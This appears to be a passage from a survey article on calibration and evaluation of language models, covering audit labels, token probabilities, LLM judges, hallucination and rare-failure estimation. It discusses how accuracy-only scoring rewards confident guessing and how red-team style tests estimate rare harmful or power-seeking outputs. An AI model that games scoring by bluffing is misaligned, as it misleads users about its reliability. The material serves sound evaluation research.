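The standard error of accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*), or 0.4/√*n*. The standard error of NLL is that value times the difference between the loss on a wrong answer and the loss on a right one. This difference is 1.39 for model A and 4.60 for model B. NLL is noisier for model B because a few large losses make up most of its average.

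With 200 labels, the audit can still distinguish the models by NLL. The true difference is 0.429, about three times its standard error, which is 0.136 if the models make their mistakes independently. No number of labels will distinguish them by accuracy, since both are right 80% of the time.

The signed calibration gap reveals model B's problem with even fewer labels. The model's confidence is always 0.99, so only its accuracy needs estimating, and with 200 labels the gap of 0.19 is nearly seven times its standard error. Even 20 labels would often be enough. A model that was right 99% of the time would make three or more mistakes in 20 answers in about 0.1% of audits, whereas model B would do so in about 79%.

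An audit can also correct a label-free estimate. The operator takes mean confidence over all traffic and subtracts the signed calibration gap measured in the audit. This is a form of prediction-powered inference. The result is unbiased however badly calibrated the model is, and it is more precise than the audit alone if confidence helps to predict which answers are right. For example, if a calibrated model has a confidence of 1.00 on half of its inputs and 0.60 on the other half, the correction reduces the standard error with 200 labels from 0.028 to 0.024, as if the audit had a third more labels. The correction does not improve precision for model B, because its confidence never varies.

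### Labels for flagged cases only

Many systems produce labels as a by-product of their decisions. Reviewers read the messages that a detector flags, and doctors examine the scans that a model passes on to them. These labels take little extra work to collect, but they can't replace a random sample. The clinic whose doctor sees only cases with confidence below 0.90 would collect no labels for model B.

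The harm detector shows what goes wrong. After the shift, reviewers find 100 harmful messages among the 590 that it flags in every 10,000. Two very different situations would produce almost the same figures:

| Per 10,000 messages | Detector has got worse | Detector is as good as before |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 200 | 111 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 90% |
| Harmful messages flagged | 100 | 100 |
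| False alarms | 490 | 494 |
| Harmful messages missed | 100 | 11 |

The reviewers' labels give a precision of 17% in both cases, so collecting more of these labels would not show which case holds. Weighting the labelled messages can't help either, because unflagged messages have no chance of being labelled.

A small random sample of unflagged messages can distinguish the two situations. In a sample of 500, reviewers should find about five harmful messages if the detector has got worse, and fewer than one if it hasn't. Each sampled message represents about 19 unflagged ones, so finding five suggests roughly 100 missed messages, with a standard error of about 43. Sensitivity would then be about 41% to 64%, which is imprecise but clearly below the old 90%. The operator can sample some kinds of message more heavily, such as those with scores just below the threshold, as long as every message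 has a known chance of selection and the operator weights each label by the inverse of that chance.

Delay can distort labels in the same way. A lender learns about a default when it happens but about a repayment only at the end of the loan. If 100 of 1,000 two-year loans default, spread evenly over the two years, the lender has 50 labels after one year, all of them defaults. A model that approved all 1,000 loans would then appear to have been wrong every time. The lender can avoid this by scoring only loans whose full term has passed, but it then learns about a shift up to two years late.

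## How do these metrics apply to language models?

An image classifier assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. A language model writes text, and the same correct answer can be worded in many ways, so someone has to decide which texts count as correct before measuring accuracy. Likelihood can mean the probability of a single word, a whole text or an answer, and these probabilities can differ greatly.

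### Token probability and perplexity

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithms add up. For a text of *m* tokens, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) writes this as

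$$\ln p(t_1 \ldots t_m) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1 \ldots t_{i-1}).$$

A long text has a tiny probability even when each token is nearly certain. If each of a thousand tokens has probability 0.99, the whole text has probability of about 0.00004. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested a confidence score that multiplies token-level confidences. The score fell close to zero for long answers, whether they were right or wrong.

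The usual remedy is to average the NLL over tokens. Perplexity is *e* raised to this average. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The reciprocal of perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls this mean the length-normalised token probability and uses it as one measure of confidence.

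Low perplexity need not mean correct answers, because most tokens in a sentence have little to do with whether it is true. Suppose a reference sentence of 20 tokens gives the year in which a bridge opened, and a single token carries the year. Two hypothetical models assign these probabilities:

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 19 other tokens | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| The correct year | 0.05 | 0.90 |
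| Perplexity of the sentence | 1.18 | 1.41 |

Model G has the better perplexity because it predicts the phrasing so well, but it would give the right year only 5% of the time. Predictable phrasing also raises the score when a model scores its own writing. If model G gives a wrong year a probability of 0.60 and writes the sentence with that year, the length-normalised probability of the sentence is 0.96.

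### The probability of an answer

Someone who asks for the capital of Australia doesn't care whether the reply is "Canberra" or "It's Canberra". The relevant quantity is the probability of the answer, summed over all its wordings. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to complete replies:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.35 |
| Canberra | 0.25 |
| It's Canberra | 0.20 |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.20 |

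The most likely single text is wrong, although the correct answer has a total probability of 0.65 when summed over all its wordings. The NLL is 1.39 if an evaluator computes it from the reference text "Canberra" alone, and 0.43 if the evaluator uses the answer's total probability.

Nobody can list every wording of a longer answer, so researchers estimate the sum by sampling. They generate several replies to the same question, group the ones with the same meaning and use each group's share as the probability of that answer. A program can compare numerical replies directly. For other text, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) counts two answers as the same if a separate model judges that each implies the other.

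An estimate of an answer's probability from sampled replies is rough unless there are many replies. With ten replies, the estimate has a standard error of 0.15 if the true probability is 0.65. If the correct answer never appears among them, its estimated probability is zero and NLL is infinite, so the Brier score is easier to use.

### Hidden reasoning and interfaces that return only text

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning usually determines the answer. Suppose that 60% of a model's chains of reasoning end in option B and 40% in option C, and that after each chain the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the option it reached. The overall probability that the model answers B is then only about 0.60. Calculating this overall probability from token probabilities would require summing over all possible chains of reasoning.

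Zollo and colleagues compared sources of confidence for nine open reasoning models on five data sets of mathematics and general questions, using 36 combinations of model and data set. AUC-ROC is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
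| Token probabilities, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Agreement across 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

Looking only at the tokens of the answer made calibration worse, as the example suggests it would.

An outside evaluator often can't compute the metrics in the first two rows. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that need a model's raw scores from those that use only its output. If an interface hides the reasoning and returns no probabilities, the evaluator can either ask the model how confident it is or sample several answers to each question. Asking takes little extra computation, but sampling multiplies the computation for each question by the number of samples.

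Stated confidence did poorly here even though Zollo and colleagues had chosen the best of ten prompts for it. Müller and colleagues found that models mostly repeat a few high scores, and that among models trained to follow instructions these scores were unrelated to accuracy. Words such as "probably" could replace the numbers, but Yeh and colleagues point out that readers attach different probabilities to the same word.

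Results for commercial models are somewhat better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models for their confidence on 200 questions and scored the replies with the Brier score. Two models beat the human tester, but several did worse than a calibrated random-guessing baseline, despite reasonable accuracy. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better.

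*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A shift towards harder questions would therefore raise the signed calibration gap even if the model's stated confidence followed the same pattern as before.

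### What post-training does to calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions, respond in ways people prefer and solve problems, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses.

Pretraining minimises NLL, which tends to produce calibrated probabilities. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short argument for a weak form of calibration. If a model assigns too much total probability to the texts whose individual probabilities exceed some threshold, multiplying those probabilities by a factor slightly below 1 and rescaling the rest would lower the loss. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore can't have this error, provided training can make that adjustment.

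The best-known measurement of a language model's calibration is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for the options closely matched how often those options were right. After reinforcement learning, calibration was much worse.

A simple reward can cause this. Suppose that, given the evidence available to a model, option B is correct with probability 0.60 and option C with probability 0.40. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. If the model answers B with probability *q* and C otherwise, its expected reward is 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 1. This reward is the linear score described earlier, which is not proper. Expected NLL would be lowest at *q* = 0.60.

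If a model is 60% confident in answer B and 40% confident in answer C, users usually want it to answer B every time. Its token probabilities would then no longer show the 60%, but it could still state that it is 60% confident. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) claims that well-behaved models "should be poorly calibrated". This claim is about a model's distribution over texts and doesn't mean that its confidence in its answers should be wrong.

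Recent work on reinforcement learning fits this account. One popular method, GRPO, generates several responses to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained this way put too much probability on a few tokens. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) attributes the loss of calibration to training on reward alone. It reports that adding a term for uncertainty gives high accuracy and good calibration, though mainly on mathematics. *RL-ARC* (2026) trains models using confidence in the reasoning process and reports better calibration and accuracy than other training methods on unfamiliar benchmarks. So it seems possible to use reinforcement learning without damaging calibration.

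The conversation format may contribute too. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

### Token probabilities that pile up on one option

Müller and colleagues examined the effect of post-training in more detail. They tested up to 20 open models from five developers on four sets of multiple-choice questions, which ranged from factual recall to expert-level science. The models included pretrained, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. For each question, the researchers recorded the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D.

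Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one answer letter for almost every question, including those they got wrong. Mistral's models were an exception. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also concentrated probability on one letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept it spread out and were calibrated about as well as their pretrained versions or better. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 tended to compare several options in their reasoning, whereas gpt-oss and Magistral committed to one early. The team suspects that differences in training explain this but could not test it, because the developers don't disclose enough about how they trained the models.

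ECE can be low even when a model's confidences have collapsed to a single value. A model that gives 0.99 to every answer has an ECE of 0.02 on easy questions that it gets right 97% of the time, and 0.49 on hard questions that it gets right half the time. The first figure is low only because the questions are easy. A histogram of the confidences would show the collapse on both sets of questions.

Müller and colleagues argue that recalibration can't recover information the scores no longer contain. That is true if the scores are identical. But probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 might still rank answers usefully, and a high enough temperature would separate them, so it is worth checking AUC-ROC before discarding the scores.

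A further experiment covered longer scientific answers, with 685,000 responses on seven data sets. The team recorded each model's stated confidence, the product of its token-level confidences, and the probability it gave the token for "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. This last measure also clustered near 1. Only the agreement between ten sampled answers was well calibrated, even on difficult questions that required several steps of reasoning.

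These results and those of Zollo and colleagues partly conflict with older advice. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that, for instruction-tuned models, stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities. In the comparison by Zollo and colleagues, stated confidence (0.268) was better calibrated than the probability of the final answer's tokens (0.296) but worse than that of the whole response (0.197). Which method is better seems to depend on the model and on which tokens are counted. Agreement did best in both 2026 studies, but both used questions whose answers a program can check or match fairly easily. Grouping essays or medical advice by meaning would be much harder.

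### Changes of language and domain

It is hard to say what counts as distribution shift for a language model, because its training data may cover most languages and subjects. Researchers usually study the narrower problem of whether a method for estimating confidence, fitted on one kind of question, works on another kind when the language model stays the same.

Zollo and colleagues designed such a method for cases where correct answers are unavailable and repeated sampling takes too much computation after deployment. Before deployment, the language model answers each practice question twice, and a program records whether the answers agree. A small statistical model learns to predict agreement from the language model's internal state at the end of one response, so the deployed method needs only one response per question. The team then recalibrates these predictions on other questions, again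 using only agreement.

For the language test, they took mathematics problems in eight languages and split the languages into two groups in four ways, such as Romance languages and all others. For each split, they fitted the method on one group and tested it on the other, then swapped the groups. They also tested transfer between two sets of mathematics problems and among three sets of general questions. Each cell gives ECE, then the Brier score.

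| | New language | New mathematics set | New question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.135, 0.169 | 0.101, 0.127 | 0.290, 0.315 |
| Stated confidence | 0.175, 0.195 | 0.135, 0.150 | 0.398, 0.409 |
| Token probabilities recalibrated on agreement | 0.081, 0.153 | 0.140, 0.153 | 0.180, 0.257 |
| Learned prediction of agreement | 0.076, 0.139 | 0.095, 0.126 | 0.157, 0.244 |
| Agreement across 100 samples | 0.045, 0.079 | 0.035, 0.066 | 0.141, 0.184 |

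Under language shift, the new method had an ECE of 0.08 and a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.14 and 0.17 for token probabilities. Under shift between mathematics sets, it hardly improved on token probabilities, and recalibrating those probabilities on the wrong set made them worse. Sampling 100 answers was best throughout, and it doesn't need practice questions, which may be unrepresentative.

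However, a model's samples can agree and still be wrong: a model that wrongly answers "Sydney" in 95 of 100 samples gets a confidence of 0.95. Zollo and colleagues prove that their method's calibration error, measured against the true rate of agreement, shrinks to zero as the number of practice questions grows. But the proof assumes no shift and doesn't show that agreed answers are right. The same danger arises when several image classifiers all make the same mistake. Müller and colleagues found no sign that wrong but consistent answers were a systematic problem on their structured tasks, but a misleading document that the model consults every time could easily cause them.

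Ordinary temperature scaling can also fail when the temperature is fitted on one dataset and used on another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four post-trained models on multiple-choice questions. The table gives the models' ECE without temperature scaling, with a temperature fitted on Alpaca (a set of general instructions), and with a temperature fitted on questions from the same multiple-choice collection.

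| Model | No scaling | Temperature from other data | Temperature from matching data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The temperature fitted to other data made calibration worse for two of the four models. A single temperature fitted to matching data reduced ECE to between 0.02 and 0.06, so the token probabilities were easy to recalibrate, but the right temperature was hard to find without matching data.

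Jin and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models to favour less certain predictions. This lowered ECE on the unfamiliar questions for all four models, to between 0.04 and 0.11. They describe accuracy as preserved, but in Mistral-7B it fell sharply, from 59.8% to 51.6%.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, because people can't read them all. If they use the grade to decide whether an answer goes out without human review, it needs to be calibrated. The audit *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tested whether a recalibration fitted on one type of task works on another, and whether the accuracy gap between the tasks is a useful warning that it won't.

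Accuracy here is the share of candidate answers that are correct, which depends more on the model that wrote them than on the judge. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the judge receives a different proportion of correct answers.

The audit used eight types of task, including arithmetic, summaries and computer code, with 40 questions each. Two small language models wrote the answers, and thirteen judges gave each answer a probability of being correct. For each judge and each ordered pair of tasks, the audit fitted a recalibration on 24 questions from the old task and tested it on 24 from the new one. It used the other 16 questions from the new task to estimate the accuracy gap or, for comparison, to fit a new recalibration directly. This gave 1,176 transfers.

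The accuracy gap between an old task and a new one doesn't show whether a judge's scores are still calibrated. For example, a judge might score half the answers on the old task 0.25 and the other half 0.75, with 25% of the first group and 75% of the second correct. On one new task, these percentages stay the same. On another, they are reversed, so answers scored 0.25 are correct 75% of the time. On all three tasks, half the answers are correct, so both accuracy gaps are zero. But calibration error is zero on the first new task and 0.50 on the second.

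The gap gives some information about calibration when combined with the judge's average score, because calibration error is at least as large as the difference between accuracy and the average score. If accuracy falls from 70% to 50% and a previously calibrated judge still gives an average score of 0.70, its calibration error is at least 0.20.

In the main set of 448 transfers, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the harm from recalibration was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.55. It dropped to 0.09 when the other model wrote the answers. Estimating the gap from the same labels as the outcome would have given a correlation of 0.44, so an evaluator who reuses labels could easily be misled. The judge's own Brier score on the 16 new labels predicted this harm better than the accuracy gap did for both sets of answers.

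The next table shows what different recalibrations did. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds of a score by one fitted number and adds another.

| Recalibration | Change in Brier score | Share of transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling, old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Correction for label shift | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature, 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
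| Platt scaling, 16 labels from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Platt scaling probably transfers badly because the constant it adds depends on how many answers were correct on the old task. Weighting the old examples by how closely they resembled the new ones made no difference, because the texts of the two tasks hardly overlapped.

The best method improved the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by giving every answer a 0.50. Raising the temperature moves every score towards 0.50, so much of the gain may come from making scores that contained little information less extreme. Most of these judges had 7 billion parameters or fewer. The strongest one tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, started at 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened its score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling with 16 new labels improved it by the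 same amount.

The audit also produced a statistical test that can use labels from both tasks to show that a recalibration must fail on the new one. In simulations, the test detected none of the failures with 256 labels per task and only 13% with 1,024. A team with a few labels should use them to recalibrate the judge, and should still check how this affects decisions. In one test with a fixed threshold of 0.50, Platt scaling fitted on other tasks improved the Brier score but cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average loss from the decisions.

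### How accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing

Language models often give false answers confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some of these errors likely and that the way developers score models helps the errors persist.

The argument about pretraining concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn Einstein's birthday because it appears many times in the training text, but it can't work out a stranger's. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

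Post-training could teach the model to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing. But if a correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero.

A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and abstaining costs nothing, the expected score of an answer is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). Answering pays when this is positive, that is, when

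$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. To set a threshold *t*, the evaluator chooses *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). (The 2025 version of the paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip, since 2 corresponds to 67%. The 2026 version has the correct value.)

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 20% chance on each of 40 others. It can answer all 100 questions or abstain on the 40.

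| Expected result on 100 questions | Answers everything | Abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65 | 57 |
| Wrong | 35 | 3 |
| Score with no penalty | 65 | 57 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 30 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −40 | 48 |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the guessing version first, although it makes nearly twelve times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues give a real example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of the questions and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

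One proposal is to state the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers aren't penalized and abstain when the penalty is high. An equivalent version of the rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, *t* points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer.

This proposal is closely related to the Brier score. Suppose a model has confidence *s* in its best answer and gives that answer whenever *s* is above the stated threshold *t*. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaged evenly over all thresholds, its score is

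$$\int_0^s y\,dt + \int_s^1 t\,dt = \frac{1+y}{2} - \frac{(s-y)^2}{2}.$$

Over many questions, the average score is half of (1 + accuracy − Brier score). The model in the table would score 0.78 if it used its true chances of being correct, 95% and 20%, as its confidence, and 0.65 if it treated every answer as certain. Testing at many thresholds therefore measures both accuracy and how well confidence matches the chance of being correct, even when an interface returns no probabilities. Testing at a single threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is on the right side of that threshold.

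### How benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Most benchmarks still don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones in 2025, including GPQA for science, SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but judging by its instructions, saying "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing some false statements.

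One alternative, ConfidenceBench, uses the Brier score, and its developers plan a public leaderboard. A recent "net score" subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. OpenAI's published principles for its models rank abstaining below a correct answer and above a wrong one, but they assign no numbers, so they don't determine when a model should guess.

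### Objections to the guessing argument

The argument shows that accuracy-only scoring creates an incentive, but not how much hallucination results. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other explanations. One is that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their ratings can favour false answers that please them. The other is a mathematical result showing that no language model can answer every possible question correctly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines these views, arguing that basic limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination and that scoring then increases it.

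Kalai and colleagues reply that a model need not answer every question. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of facts could answer the questions it covers and output "I don't know" for the rest, so it would never hallucinate. This refutes the claim that hallucination is unavoidable, but such a program would be of little use. For a general assistant, the practical question is how many correct answers it must give up to avoid a given number of errors. When Kalai and colleagues made four leading models abstain whenever two of their own answers disagreed, the models made fewer errors on SimpleQA but also gave fewer correct answers.

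Hallucination has declined even though accuracy has remained the main score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, especially when reasoning. Developers evidently have other reasons to reduce errors, such as customer complaints, and these may matter more than leaderboards.

Penalties also work only if the model can usefully estimate its chance of being right. A model that is 95% confident on questions it gets right half the time will answer them even at a stated threshold of 90%, and lose an average of 4 points per question. The score reveals this overconfidence, which an instruction in the prompt doesn't remove.

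Finally, models exposed to much the same leaderboards behave very differently. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed the reply "NA". The models made up answers for between 0.5% (gpt-5-nano) and 92% (llama-3.2-3b-instruct) of the names. This suggests that training and model size matter a great deal, although some developers may care less about benchmark scores. A test with only invented names has the opposite bias to accuracy, because a model that always replied "NA" would get a perfect score.

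## Can probabilities reveal failures too rare to count?

A language model that passes 10,000 independent tests may still fail hundreds of times a day if it handles a million requests daily. A model with a true failure rate of *p* would pass all the tests with probability (1 − *p*)^10,000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.03%, or 300 failures per million requests. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after *n* trials without an event is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* reminds surgeons not to assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

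The true failure rate may be much lower than this limit, but lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. The rule also holds only if the tests detect every failure. When a medical trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If a grader notices only half of a model's failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

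A deployed network receives far more requests than it was tested on, as well as different kinds of requests. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests has a 90% chance of never appearing in 10,000 tests. At a million requests a day, it would occur about ten times daily, even if the requests came from the same distribution as the tests.

### Probabilities of outputs that never appear

A pass-fail test records only the output the model happened to produce. Suppose that on every input, model J gives a bad output a probability of 10⁻⁹ and model K gives it 10⁻⁵. Both would probably pass 10,000 tests. But at a million requests a day, model K would fail about ten times a day and model J about once every three years. Measuring the probability of the bad output on each input would distinguish the two models, much as NLL distinguished models A and B.

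Real models assign small probabilities to outputs that ordinary tests miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

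Some of this rise could come from errors by the grading model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one "harmful" reply in 10,000 samples, even if the tested model never produced any. The lower figure for Olmo suggests that the grader wrongly flags replies less often than this, at least for Olmo.

### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers forecast how high those probabilities will be in a much larger set of queries than the one tested.

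The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the score that, say, only one query in 100,000 should reach.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives the reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the highest values follow one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, whose tail is a straight line on this plot.

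If the line holds, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. It should then fall to about 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000, giving a probability of 1.7%. The team would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries, although no test query was likely to produce it even in 1,000. The forecast is sensitive to the measured probabilities. If the second value had been 10^−4.5, the same calculation would give 0.3%.

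Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

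| Forecast | Mean error, top-ten line | Mean error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Underestimates give developers false confidence, and the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

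The last row matters even when no single query is dangerous. If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, there is a 63% chance that at least one produces a bad output.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, or of a keyword in it, because that takes only a single pass through the model. They did not count replies that gave the same information in other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 complete replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

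They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or similar options in multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions). The average error was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. When no tested prompt had made the bad option more likely than the alternative, which is when a forecast is most needed, the error was 0.14, against 0.18 for the baseline.

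### Estimating one in a billion

An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), deals with even smaller probabilities, but in a simpler setting. It estimates how often a random input makes a model rank a particular token first. The models were small transformers with one, two or four layers that always output their top token, so only the inputs were random. Each input was a string of independently chosen tokens, such as Spanish words or pieces of Python code.

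Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to get reference probabilities, then picked target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 model runs, too few to expect the model to output the target token even once under ordinary sampling.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event common, then weights the samples to correct for this. If an input has a probability of one in a million in the original distribution and one in ten in the new one, each hit counts as 0.00001, the ratio of the two. A tenth of the samples are hits, so the estimate is still one in a million. One method raised the probability of each token separately, according to how much it favoured the target. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it could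 also find combinations of tokens that mattered.

The other two methods extrapolated from ordinary samples. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The second, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), split each internal activation into two parts and recombined the parts from different inputs. This turned 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent.

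| Average loss (lower is better) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The loss is *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1, where *p* is the reference probability and *q* the estimate. It is a proper score and is larger for underestimates than for overestimates by the same factor. A tenfold underestimate gives a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate.

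Importance sampling did best, but it has to find inputs that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. One can estimate the probability of a chosen hash by treating the output as random, even though nobody can find an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in extrapolation despite its worse results.

They care about such small probabilities partly because distribution shift can make rare inputs common. If no input becomes more than *r* times as likely, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of *r*. For example, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would stay at or below 0.1% as long as no input became more than a million times as likely. An attacker can easily exceed that limit by always sending a particular long prompt that has almost no probability in normal traffic.

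### A retest without the known answers

Wu and Hilton's ranking depended on adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the reference probabilities, which a real auditor would not have. They made this adjustment because some estimates were exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets. QLD became the strongest of the older methods, although it tended to overestimate.

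Their own method approaches the rare event in stages, since a one-in-a-billion chance is the same as nine successive one-in-ten chances. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer one. QLD did better when underestimates counted much more. The best estimator therefore depends on how much each kind of error matters, as does the choice between the Brier score and log loss.

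For the rarest targets, even the reference values are uncertain. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to about four hits in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu say their method provides diagnostic evidence and is "not a formal safety-certification method".

### Whole replies from larger models

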